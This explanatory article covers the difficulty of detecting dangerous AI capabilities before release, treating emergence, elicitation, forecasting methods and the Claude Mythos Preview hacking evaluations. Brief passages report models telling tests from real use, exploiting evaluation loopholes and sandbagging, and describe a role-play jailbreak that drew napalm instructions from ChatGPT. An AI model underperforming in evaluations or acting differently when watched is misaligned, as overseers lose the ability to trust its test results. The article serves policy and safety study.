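# The unexpected capabilities problem in frontier AI regulation

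## What is the unexpected capabilities problem?

The unexpected capabilities problem is the difficulty of knowing, before an advanced AI model reaches the public, what dangerous things it can do. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues named the problem in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) and used it to argue that the most advanced models need their own regulation. They also described the deployment safety problem, which is that developers cannot reliably stop a model in public use from causing harm, and the proliferation problem, which is that models spread quickly beyond their developers' control.

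The white paper came out in July 2023, eight months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and the AI industry, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which were all building the kind of model the paper is about. According to a note on the title page, authorship does not mean that an author or their employer endorses every claim. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager raised the conflict of interest themselves in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and called readers' suspicion of a bias towards industry "healthy".

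The unexpected capabilities problem concerns foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. The language model behind ChatGPT, for example, learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text, and could then translate, summarise, answer questions and write code. *Frontier AI Regulation* defines a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. Its examples include enabling a non-expert to make a new biological weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control. A capability here means something a model can do when someone prompts, equips and directs it well, even if it never does it unasked.

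The definition uses the word "could" because most of the precautions the authors propose apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. It leaves out narrow systems, such as a drug-discovery program that returned more than 40,000 candidates when researchers set it to look for toxic molecules. In such cases the developer intends the danger or can foresee it, and a more targeted law can deal with it. The authors conceded that their definition was too loose for a statute, and some of them would have preferred one based on new and broad capabilities, without a judgement about danger. The boundary is still loose in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It also counts agents and other systems built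 on top of the models.

### How the argument runs

As developers have added compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), overall performance has tended to improve smoothly. The usual measure is loss, a model's error on its training objective, which for a language model means how badly it predicts the next token. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate loss to a model's size, data or training compute. Developers can use these formulas to estimate a large model's loss before training it.

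But users and regulators care about particular abilities, which are harder to predict from the loss curve. Markus Anderljung gave the example of arithmetic in a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A model learning to add two four-digit numbers may first learn that the answer has four or five digits, and fill them in more or less at random. At some point in training it learns a method that actually does the sum, and its score rises sharply. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so one small skill can improve suddenly and barely change it. Anderljung and colleagues list modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi among the abilities that have appeared suddenly. Such abilities are called emergent, meaning that they are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not foreseeable from the smaller models' results. Researchers dispute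 how far the jumps result from the way the abilities are scored, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix.

If forecasts fail, a developer can still test the finished model, but a foundation model has no fixed job, and the list of abilities it might have is far too long for anyone to test them all. If an ability appears once in a hundred trials, the testers know the model has it, but if it never appears, they know only that it didn't appear in those trials. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* compares the testers to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are.

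Even for a task that is on the list, the result depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester prompted it badly. The standard example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, a language model, like many people, will say that the ball costs ten cents. When told to reason step by step, it gives the correct answer, five cents. GPT-3 had been widely available to researchers for nine months before anyone discovered how well this works, according to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024), a later restatement of the problem that calls the capabilities "unpredictable."

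Step-by-step prompting is also one of the paper's post-deployment enhancements, techniques that make a model more capable after its release. The authors list five.

| Technique | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training on data for one task, which changes the model's parameters | A language model that detects propaganda after training on labelled samples |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | An instruction to work through a problem in steps | Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question |
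| External tool use | Access to other software while answering | A calculator or a search engine |
| Automated prompt engineering | A language model writes and tries out prompts in search of better ones | Asking a model to guess which instruction produced a set of answers |
| Foundation model programs | Standard ways of building a model into a larger program | LangChain, a framework for such applications |

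Some of these techniques are harder to test for than others. Step-by-step prompting was already possible when GPT-3 came out, and a tester who had thought of it would have seen the better performance. But a tester cannot try a model with a tool that nobody has built yet, or after fine-tuning on data that a customer has yet to collect. The authors compare the model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools available. The combination of model and tools can improve while the model itself stays the same.

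Users discover many of a model's capabilities. Anderljung suggested, without being sure, that OpenAI did not really intend GPT-3 to write code, but the internet text it was trained on contained a lot of code, and people found that the model could write it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2023 that a developer has to release a model to a million people before learning some of what it can do. Gradual release is therefore an important way to learn about a model, but some of that knowledge comes only after the release.

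The last step is that a model may behave one way in tests and another in use, so that the dangerous behaviour first appears in public. The authors treated this as a longer-term worry, but it has become relevant sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with input from more than 100 experts, reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

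### Three claims in one

In its heading for this problem, the paper states that dangerous capabilities can arise "unpredictably and undetected". The phrase combines three claims: that a capability appears abruptly, that nobody forecast it, and that it is present but nobody has found it. These are often true together, but any one can be true without the others.

Suppose a company trains four models, each with ten times the compute of the one before. It tests each model on 100 programs, each with a hidden security flaw, and counts how many of the flaws the model can find.

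Suppose the scores are 0, 1, 2 and 70. The jump to 70 is abrupt, but it didn't surprise the engineers. They had also been tracking how much of each flaw the models described correctly, had used that to predict a score of about 70, and confirmed the score the day training ended.

Now suppose the scores rise steadily, from 10 to 25, 40 and then 55, but the company's forecasters had expected the skill to level off at 40. The forecast was wrong, even though the scores did not jump and testing revealed the higher score immediately.

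In a final case, the climb is still steady and the forecast of 55 is correct, but the fourth model needs differently worded instructions from the other three. The testers reuse the old wording, record a score of 5, decide that the forecast was wrong and release the model. A week later, a user words the request better and gets 55, so the only failure was in detecting the capability.

The distinction matters because evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. The charts of sudden gains in arithmetic are evidence about abruptness, and about forecasting if nobody had a better predictor. The nine months with GPT-3 are evidence about detection. A company that measures an unforeseen jump before release can still hold the model back, but one that has missed a capability does not know it has a decision to make. The case for regulation therefore depends most on the failure to detect, which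 would remain even if every capability grew smoothly. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) later lists disagreement among forecasters, abrupt emergence and unpredictable failures as separate reasons why governments cannot prepare for AI by prediction alone.

### Surprising conduct

A model's behaviour can also surprise people without revealing a new capability. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which was published two months before the white paper and shares several of its authors, distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. When two researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied with a definition of the word "distribute". The Centre for Future Generations cites this as a sign of behaviours and skills that developers do not know about. The behaviour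 was unknown, but it showed no new skill, since ChatGPT was already known to be able to define common words.

Testers assess a model's propensities by watching what it does under ordinary conditions, and its capabilities by pushing it as hard as they can. A model that has never written malicious code unasked may still write it very well when a criminal asks. For that reason, Shevlane and colleagues propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends itself.

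A model's conduct matters to this problem when a propensity conceals a capability. In experiments, some models have performed worse in evaluations than elsewhere, a pattern that Bengio and colleagues call "sandbagging".

### Safeguards and spread

The deployment safety problem would exist even if developers knew every capability of their models. Developers cannot specify precisely what they want a model to do, and users find ways around its refusals. Anderljung and Korinek recount that in April 2023 a user got ChatGPT to give instructions for making napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story. The same request is also often harmless from one person and harmful from another, and the developer cannot tell which person is asking. For example, someone who requests persuasive copy may want it for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

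Unknown capabilities make this worse because a developer cannot design a safeguard for something it does not know the model can do. It can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents if it knows that the model can answer them. It has only general defences against a capability that nobody has found, such as monitoring how people use the model. The authors conclude that safeguards need to have some hope of working against unknown dangers as well as known ones.

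If a model has already spread when its developer discovers an unexpected capability, the developer may be unable to act on the discovery. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, but running a finished one was far cheaper, so many more people could misuse a model than could build it. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and they cannot reverse such a release. Other models leak. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Rivals also reproduce results. Researchers published OpenFold, which matches DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2, about two years after the original. "Frontier AI Regulation" uses these cases to show that capabilities spread, and notes that the speeds are not necessarily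 typical.

In the bad scenario Anderljung described to 80,000 Hours, a developer trains a model, adds safeguards and releases it widely. Then someone discovers a capability that should never have been widely available. By then it is too late to contain the model, because other people have copies of its parameters on their own machines.

### Where regulation would have to act

Many existing and proposed AI rules apply at the point of use, setting conditions for AI in areas such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues think such rules are valuable but apply too late to solve this problem. A rule on how hospitals use a general-purpose model doesn't restrict a person who uses the same model to plan an attack, and criminals and hostile governments are the users least likely to follow any rule. Regulators also can't tell in advance which sectors or users to watch if nobody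 knows what a model can do.

They conclude that regulation must cover development, release and the period after release. Release is the last point at which a developer can keep a model to itself. Oversight is necessary afterwards because users and new techniques keep adding to what the model can do. The case for regulating development rests as much on proliferation as on unexpected capabilities, because thieves can take a model before its release. During development, a developer can also test checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, and change course. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, adds that developers can adjust the training data or teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which its users cannot do.

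In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that no broadly capable model to date appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, including some models that testers had explicitly checked for them. They called the probability that the next generation of models would be dangerous "ambiguous", but high enough to justify targeted regulation.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it network access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' hacking exercises. The result is evidence of growing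 danger, but not of a failure to detect capabilities, because the institute was testing for that ability.

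## Can new abilities be predicted before a model is trained?

Nine months before ChatGPT came out, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that scaling laws made large models less risky to invest in because developers could predict a model's loss, but that nobody could predict its abilities in the same way.

Their clearest example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained in several sizes. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80% right. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%. The versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

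In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They called these abilities emergent and concluded that nobody could predict them just by extrapolating from the smaller models. This is true if the forecaster has only the smaller models' scores, because scores that are all zero show no trend to extend. But something else about those models might show a trend, and most later work on forecasting has looked for one.

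Experts misjudged what a model would need to succeed at Word in Context, a test of whether it can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, given one worked example, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected the model's design or its training objective, and suggested training a different kind of model at a similar size. Google's PaLM later did better than chance without that change of design, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

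The type of task did not help predict which abilities would emerge either. Two of the authors sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, by whether the scores rose smoothly, jumped or stayed flat, and found no clear pattern. Relatively few of the arithmetic tasks were emergent, although some of the first examples of emergence were in arithmetic.

The gaps between model sizes may also make progress look more abrupt on the charts than it was. GPT-3 had no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the larger model took nearly fourteen times as much compute to train. A score that rose steadily across that gap would look the same on the chart as one that jumped.

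### Do the jumps come from the scoring?

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that sudden jumps in ability come mainly from the measures researchers choose. Suppose a model's loss on each token is (N/c)^α, where N is its number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. As the model grows, its loss falls smoothly, and its chance of getting a token right, p = exp(−(N/c)^α), rises smoothly. But many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10, which is about 0.001 when p is 0.5 and 0.35 when p is 0.9.

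| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

If an answer is ten tokens long and errors are independent, raising a model's accuracy per token from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the average number of wrong tokens from five to two, and the share of perfect answers rises from 0.1% to 11%. Raising accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one wrong token on average, but the share of perfect answers rises from 35% to 90%. A researcher who counts wrong tokens will therefore see steady improvement, while one who counts perfect answers in the same data will see what looks like a sudden breakthrough.

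Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by asking four GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The sharp rise disappeared when they counted how many tokens were wrong in each answer. They also wrote more test questions, because 100 questions are too few to distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero. With the larger tests, even the smallest model scored above chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published BIG-Bench results to study model families that the researchers could not query directly. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, one requiring an exact match with the correct answer and the other giving full marks or none on a multiple-choice question. That could partly reflect how often BIG-Bench uses those measures. A more informative test rescored tasks on which Google's LaMDA models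 had shown jumps, using the Brier score, which depends on how much probability a model gives to each option, and the jumps disappeared. The researchers also created new "emergent" abilities in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any, by choosing a measure with a sharp enough cutoff between success and failure.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported the result under a heading that called emergent abilities a mirage. Schaeffer suggested that people could perhaps put the worry about unpredictable emergent capabilities "to bed".

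Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they could not tell from the loss at what model size the scores would start to rise. They also rescored three tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained.

Later studies found more jumps that remain when the measure is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored models on MMLU and a Chinese exam, C-Eval, using the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer. Performance still rose sharply only once the training loss fell below a certain threshold, and until then the Brier score was no better than guessing. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous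 measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed suddenly at the same time. The choice of measure therefore explains many of the jumps, but probably not all.

### What a smooth curve is worth

Anderljung and colleagues replied to the objection in an appendix to the 2023 white paper. They argued first that the all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters. People care how often a self-driving car crashes and whether the answer to a mathematical problem is right. The same applies to danger, because an attack that needs ten steps fails if the attacker gets only five of them right.

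Their second argument was that forecasters often do not know in advance which smooth measure to use. If a model gets an arithmetic problem wrong, one researcher might measure how far its answer is from the correct number. Another might count the mistaken operations, so that multiplying instead of dividing counts as one error, however far off the answer is. The two measures can give different forecasts.

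The formula p^10 supports both sides. If small models show that p will be between 0.90 and 0.91, the score will be between 35% and 39%, which is a useful forecast even if the increase would look like a jump on a chart. But if the forecast for p is between 0.85 and 0.95, the score could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. A 1% error in p becomes roughly a 10% error in the score, and the multiplier grows with the length of the answer. For a fifty-token answer, a p between 0.85 and 0.95 gives scores from 0.03% to about 8%.

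The formula also assumes that each token is right or wrong independently of the others, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged is not true. Suppose a model can apply the method for 90% of the problems and gets every token right on those, but every token wrong on the rest. Its p is 0.9, so the formula predicts a score of 35%, but its actual score is 90%. A forecaster who predicted p exactly and used the formula would underestimate the score by 55 points.

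Schaeffer's team made a good case that many abilities grow less abruptly than they appear to, but this does not resolve the safety concern. Forecasters can extend a smooth curve, but evidence from actual forecasts is needed to show whether their predictions are accurate enough to act on.

### How well forecasts have worked

A year later, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they checked how closely the model's result followed training compute at each step of turning its raw probabilities into a score.

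On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation between compute and the log probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% after the usual next step, which is to ignore every word that is not one of the options and compare the options with each other. Converting the result to right or wrong reduced the share further. The Brier score, which in 2023 had smoothed out the jumps, did little to restore the relationship.

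To forecast a model's score on a multiple-choice test, a forecaster has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change, as well as that of the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong option 1%, with the rest spread over words that are not options. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The probability of the correct answer has doubled, as a scaling law might predict, but the model now chooses the wrong one. The study explains why forecasts fail on general tests of comprehension, reasoning and knowledge, but it did not forecast the score of a larger model or include a test designed for a dangerous capability.

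Performance on many tasks is hard to predict from smaller models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study, also led by Lourie, which found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. Some scores jump, some get worse as models grow, and some fall before they rise. The 2026 paper is more optimistic about predicting loss, a measure of a model's prediction error. It finds scaling laws for loss even in models with 4 million parameters, provided that researchers search through enough training settings. Trying 16 combinations of settings at each model size did not produce a reliable law, but trying 256 produced an accurate one. The team fitted the law on models of up to 34 million parameters and tested it on one about eight times larger. Even then, they warn, small errors compound when researchers extrapolate.

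Other researchers have looked for ways to get useful information from models that score zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 Snell and colleagues fine-tuned a family of models on varying amounts of data from the task and fitted a curve to the amount of data. Fine-tuning makes the task easier for a small model, so its score gives some information about how a larger one would do.

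Van Adrichem and colleagues make the task easier with hints. They show the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or they let a stronger model that has seen the solution influence each token. With enough help, even a weak model gets some answers right. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and extra help has much the same effect as extra compute. In its simplest form, their formula for accuracy is σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃), where C is the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. They estimate the three β values from small models at many levels of help, then predict the large model's accuracy without help by putting in its compute and setting H to zero.

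The team tested the new method on Delphi, a family of models trained at different scales, using GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Without hints, models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP scored near zero, while the 10^23 FLOP model scored 25.9%. This is the pattern Wei and colleagues called emergent. The new method predicted the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points using only models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models missed by 13 points, and by 12 even when the team added models of up to 10^22 FLOP. Across several model families and harder tests, including a mathematics competition, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

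That is strong evidence against the view that an emergent ability is unpredictable by nature. It is a less complete answer to the problem facing a developer or regulator:

- The large models already existed, so the researchers were not forecasting in advance of training.
- The forecasts needed several copies of the small Delphi models, trained from different random starting points. With one copy of each, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.
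- The thousandfold forecast used a stronger model as a teacher. The simpler kinds of hint each missed by a wide margin beyond a tenfold increase in compute, although averaging them helped.
- The main results leave out cases in which every model scored zero, because predicting another zero would be trivial. A regulator may want to know precisely whether the next model will stay at zero on a weapons task.

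The team recommend trying the method on safety evaluations but did not do so themselves. The method also requires a correct worked solution for each problem. These are easy to find for school mathematics, but a complete solution to a problem in weapons design would itself be dangerous.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method, which predicts a model's later performance from its own early training. The method gives the model an expert's solution and records, at each token, how highly the model ranks the expert's choice and how certain its prediction is. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still rank the right next step highly. Measures built from these records predicted later accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute, with roughly half the error of existing methods. This would help a developer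 decide partway through training whether to continue. The paper's reasoning benchmarks cover mathematics, science, professional knowledge and programming. These subjects are relevant to some dangerous work, but the benchmarks do not test that work directly.

All these methods need the small models to contain some trace of the ability. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) show why there may be very little. They trained language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, adding new tasks to the training data at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. Their explanation, first worked out in a simpler system, is that a small model learns a little from each rare example and then loses it while training on common material. A larger model has room to learn the common material well, after which that material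 causes only weak updates and what the model has learned from the rare examples can build up.

If a dangerous skill depends on material that is rare in the training data, small models may be a poor guide to it, whichever measure researchers use. In the simpler system, Huang and colleagues could still calculate how large a model had to be to learn a given feature, but they knew how often each task appeared and how complex it was. Developers of frontier models would have to estimate both for skills they may not have thought of.

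### Averages and single abilities

Average performance across many tasks is easier to forecast, because sudden gains on some tasks have less effect on the average. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A forecaster could have extended that trend without knowing how the next model worked.

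Even this trend did not hold exactly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, five points above the previous record, and Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November noted that it had beaten the earlier trend. In their 2023 white paper, Anderljung and colleagues cite an earlier case in which DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and later GPT-4, did better on MMLU than forecasters had expected. Those forecasters underestimated the speed of progress on a broad exam, which is a different mistake from missing a sudden jump in one skill.

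The larger limitation for regulation is that regulators cannot tell from an index score which abilities a model has. Two models with the same score can differ in what they know about viruses or computer security. A forecast that the next model will score 14 points higher gives a government some idea of how fast to prepare, but not of whether that model will help a novice make a weapon.

Experts still disagree about the emergence of new abilities, according to Bengio and colleagues' 2026 safety report, but the studies since 2023 narrow the disagreement somewhat. Researchers can now predict some abilities that once seemed unpredictable if they have a test, correct solutions and a well-matched family of smaller models. They have much less evidence about dangerous capabilities, and none of these methods can predict a score on a test that nobody has written.

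## Do tests before release find dangerous capabilities?

A developer can test a finished model instead of forecasting what it will do. But if the model fails a test, that shows only that this version did not succeed with the prompts, tools and computation the testers gave it. A test score is therefore a lower bound on capability, and the model's true capability may be slightly or much higher.

The number of attempts alone can greatly affect whether a test finds a dangerous capability. If a model succeeds at an attack 1% of the time, a tester who tries it 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it succeed, while an attacker who tries 1,000 times is almost certain to succeed. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 found new flaws in 5% of software projects with one attempt per project, and in over 33% with thirty, which cost about $45 per task.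 Models several generations older also produced impressive results when run repeatedly.

### Prompts and tools

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues measured how much step-by-step prompting improves a model's performance. They tested an already released OpenAI model on two sets of arithmetic word problems, MultiArith and GSM8K. After each question they added "Let's think step by step", let the model write out its reasoning, then fed the reasoning back and asked for the final answer.

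| What the model received | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight solved examples, without reasoning | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight solved examples, with reasoning | 93.0% | 48.7% |

A tester who knew only the first two methods would have thought the model could solve about a third of the MultiArith problems. But no single prompt is best for every task. On a test of everyday knowledge, step-by-step prompting lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%. On another, StrategyQA, changing only the phrase used to request the final answer raised the score from 12.7% to 54.3%.

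*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts the gains from many such techniques on a common scale. An enhancement's "compute-equivalent gain" is how many times as much training compute a model would need to do equally well on a test without the enhancement. For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, and it then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20.

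Most enhancements in the survey had a gain of more than 5. The estimates come from other researchers' published results, and Davidson and colleagues do not have high confidence in any single one. The gains are also often specific to one kind of task, whereas extra training compute tends to improve a model on all kinds of tasks.

These techniques are cheap enough for many people to use. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start before a model reaches the capability level that people consider dangerous. The size of the buffer is hard to set because it has to allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

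### How much computation testers allow

Newer models often work as agents that run commands, read the results and try again, using tokens at every step. Testers usually cap tokens to keep costs down. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published tests of models released by November 2025, with much higher caps. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the institute's hacking tasks remained unsolved until it raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average attempt at the higher cap cost only about $10.

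Each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so testers who want to find the highest rate a model can reach have to double the tokens again for each further gain.

A token cap also hides a model's ability to do the hardest tasks first, because models need more tokens for tasks that take human experts longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task that the best models can complete 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, they could complete tasks that take an expert about two hours, and with 50 million, tasks that take about 14 hours. AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, and performance was still rising at 100 million, the highest cap in the tests.

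Extra computation helps more with some tasks than with others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Scores in mathematics and hacking kept rising well past the usual token caps, but on HealthBench, a medical test, more tokens made little difference. AISI found that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an attack and seeing whether it succeeds. A model cannot check a laboratory procedure that way, so the hacking results may not carry over to biological weapons. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually gain more from large token budgets, so a cap that was adequate for one generation may hide much more of the next generation's capability.

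### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to do something useful to an attacker, such as take control of the computer. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but poor at writing exploits. It had found several flaws in the Firefox browser, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview did so 181 times and achieved partial control 29 more times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and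 had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

The Firefox test was easier than a real attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains that the testers removed the browser's process sandbox and some other defences. Almost every successful run used the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still outperformed the earlier models when the testers removed those flaws.

AISI's own tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended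 networks.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) added results from ExploitGym, a new benchmark of 898 known flaws.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws from a description | 67% | 83% | Anthropic |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 | AISI |
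| Working exploits in ExploitGym | 15 | 157 | Cheng and colleagues |
| Full control in about 7,000 runs on open-source code | 0 | 10 | Carlini and colleagues |

The average number of steps rose by about a third, while completed attacks went from none to three in ten. This fits the argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that all-or-nothing measures make progress look more abrupt.

### How unexpected was it?

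Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well models develop exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A forecaster who had extended the trend would have correctly predicted that models would get better at hacking, but would have expected this level of skill at around the end of 2026, which is a substantial error for anyone planning defences.

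Mythos Preview was a less obvious advance in finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in the code of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool that other AI systems had already examined. There had also been a warning in February, when Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws before its release.

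Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these skills, which "emerged" from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If so, the model is a strong example of the 2023 white paper's argument, because the developer's efforts to improve its programming also made it better at hacking. The system card provides some indirect support. On Anthropic's own index of general capability, progress in the period leading up to Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company divided the two periods.

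A rival explanation is that Anthropic trained the model directly on hacking. Hacking is well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. There is plenty of open-source software to practise on, and a program can easily check whether an attack worked. Targeted training would also tend to produce a jump concentrated in one skill. But this explanation is conjecture from outside the company, and it contradicts Anthropic's direct statement.

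Anthropic had worked on related skills. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it assigned a small team to improve the model at finding and patching flaws, while deliberately avoiding work on advanced exploitation. It has also advertised for researchers to join a "Cybersecurity RL team" (RL is reinforcement learning) working on secure coding and other defensive skills. These facts don't show how the company trained Mythos Preview, but they suggest a middle possibility, that training for defence also improved attack. Carlini and colleagues note that the improvements that help a model patch flaws also help it exploit them.

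A developer that trains a model to hack knows to test for hacking. But if dangerous skills arise as by-products of general progress, the developer has to look for them in fields where it has done no special work.

### What the testers caught and missed

Anthropic found the capability before any general release and restricted access because of it, although its safety policy did not require the restriction. Testing before release is supposed to produce this outcome. But the company was already tracking hacking skills closely, so the case is weaker evidence that developers would find a danger they were not looking for.

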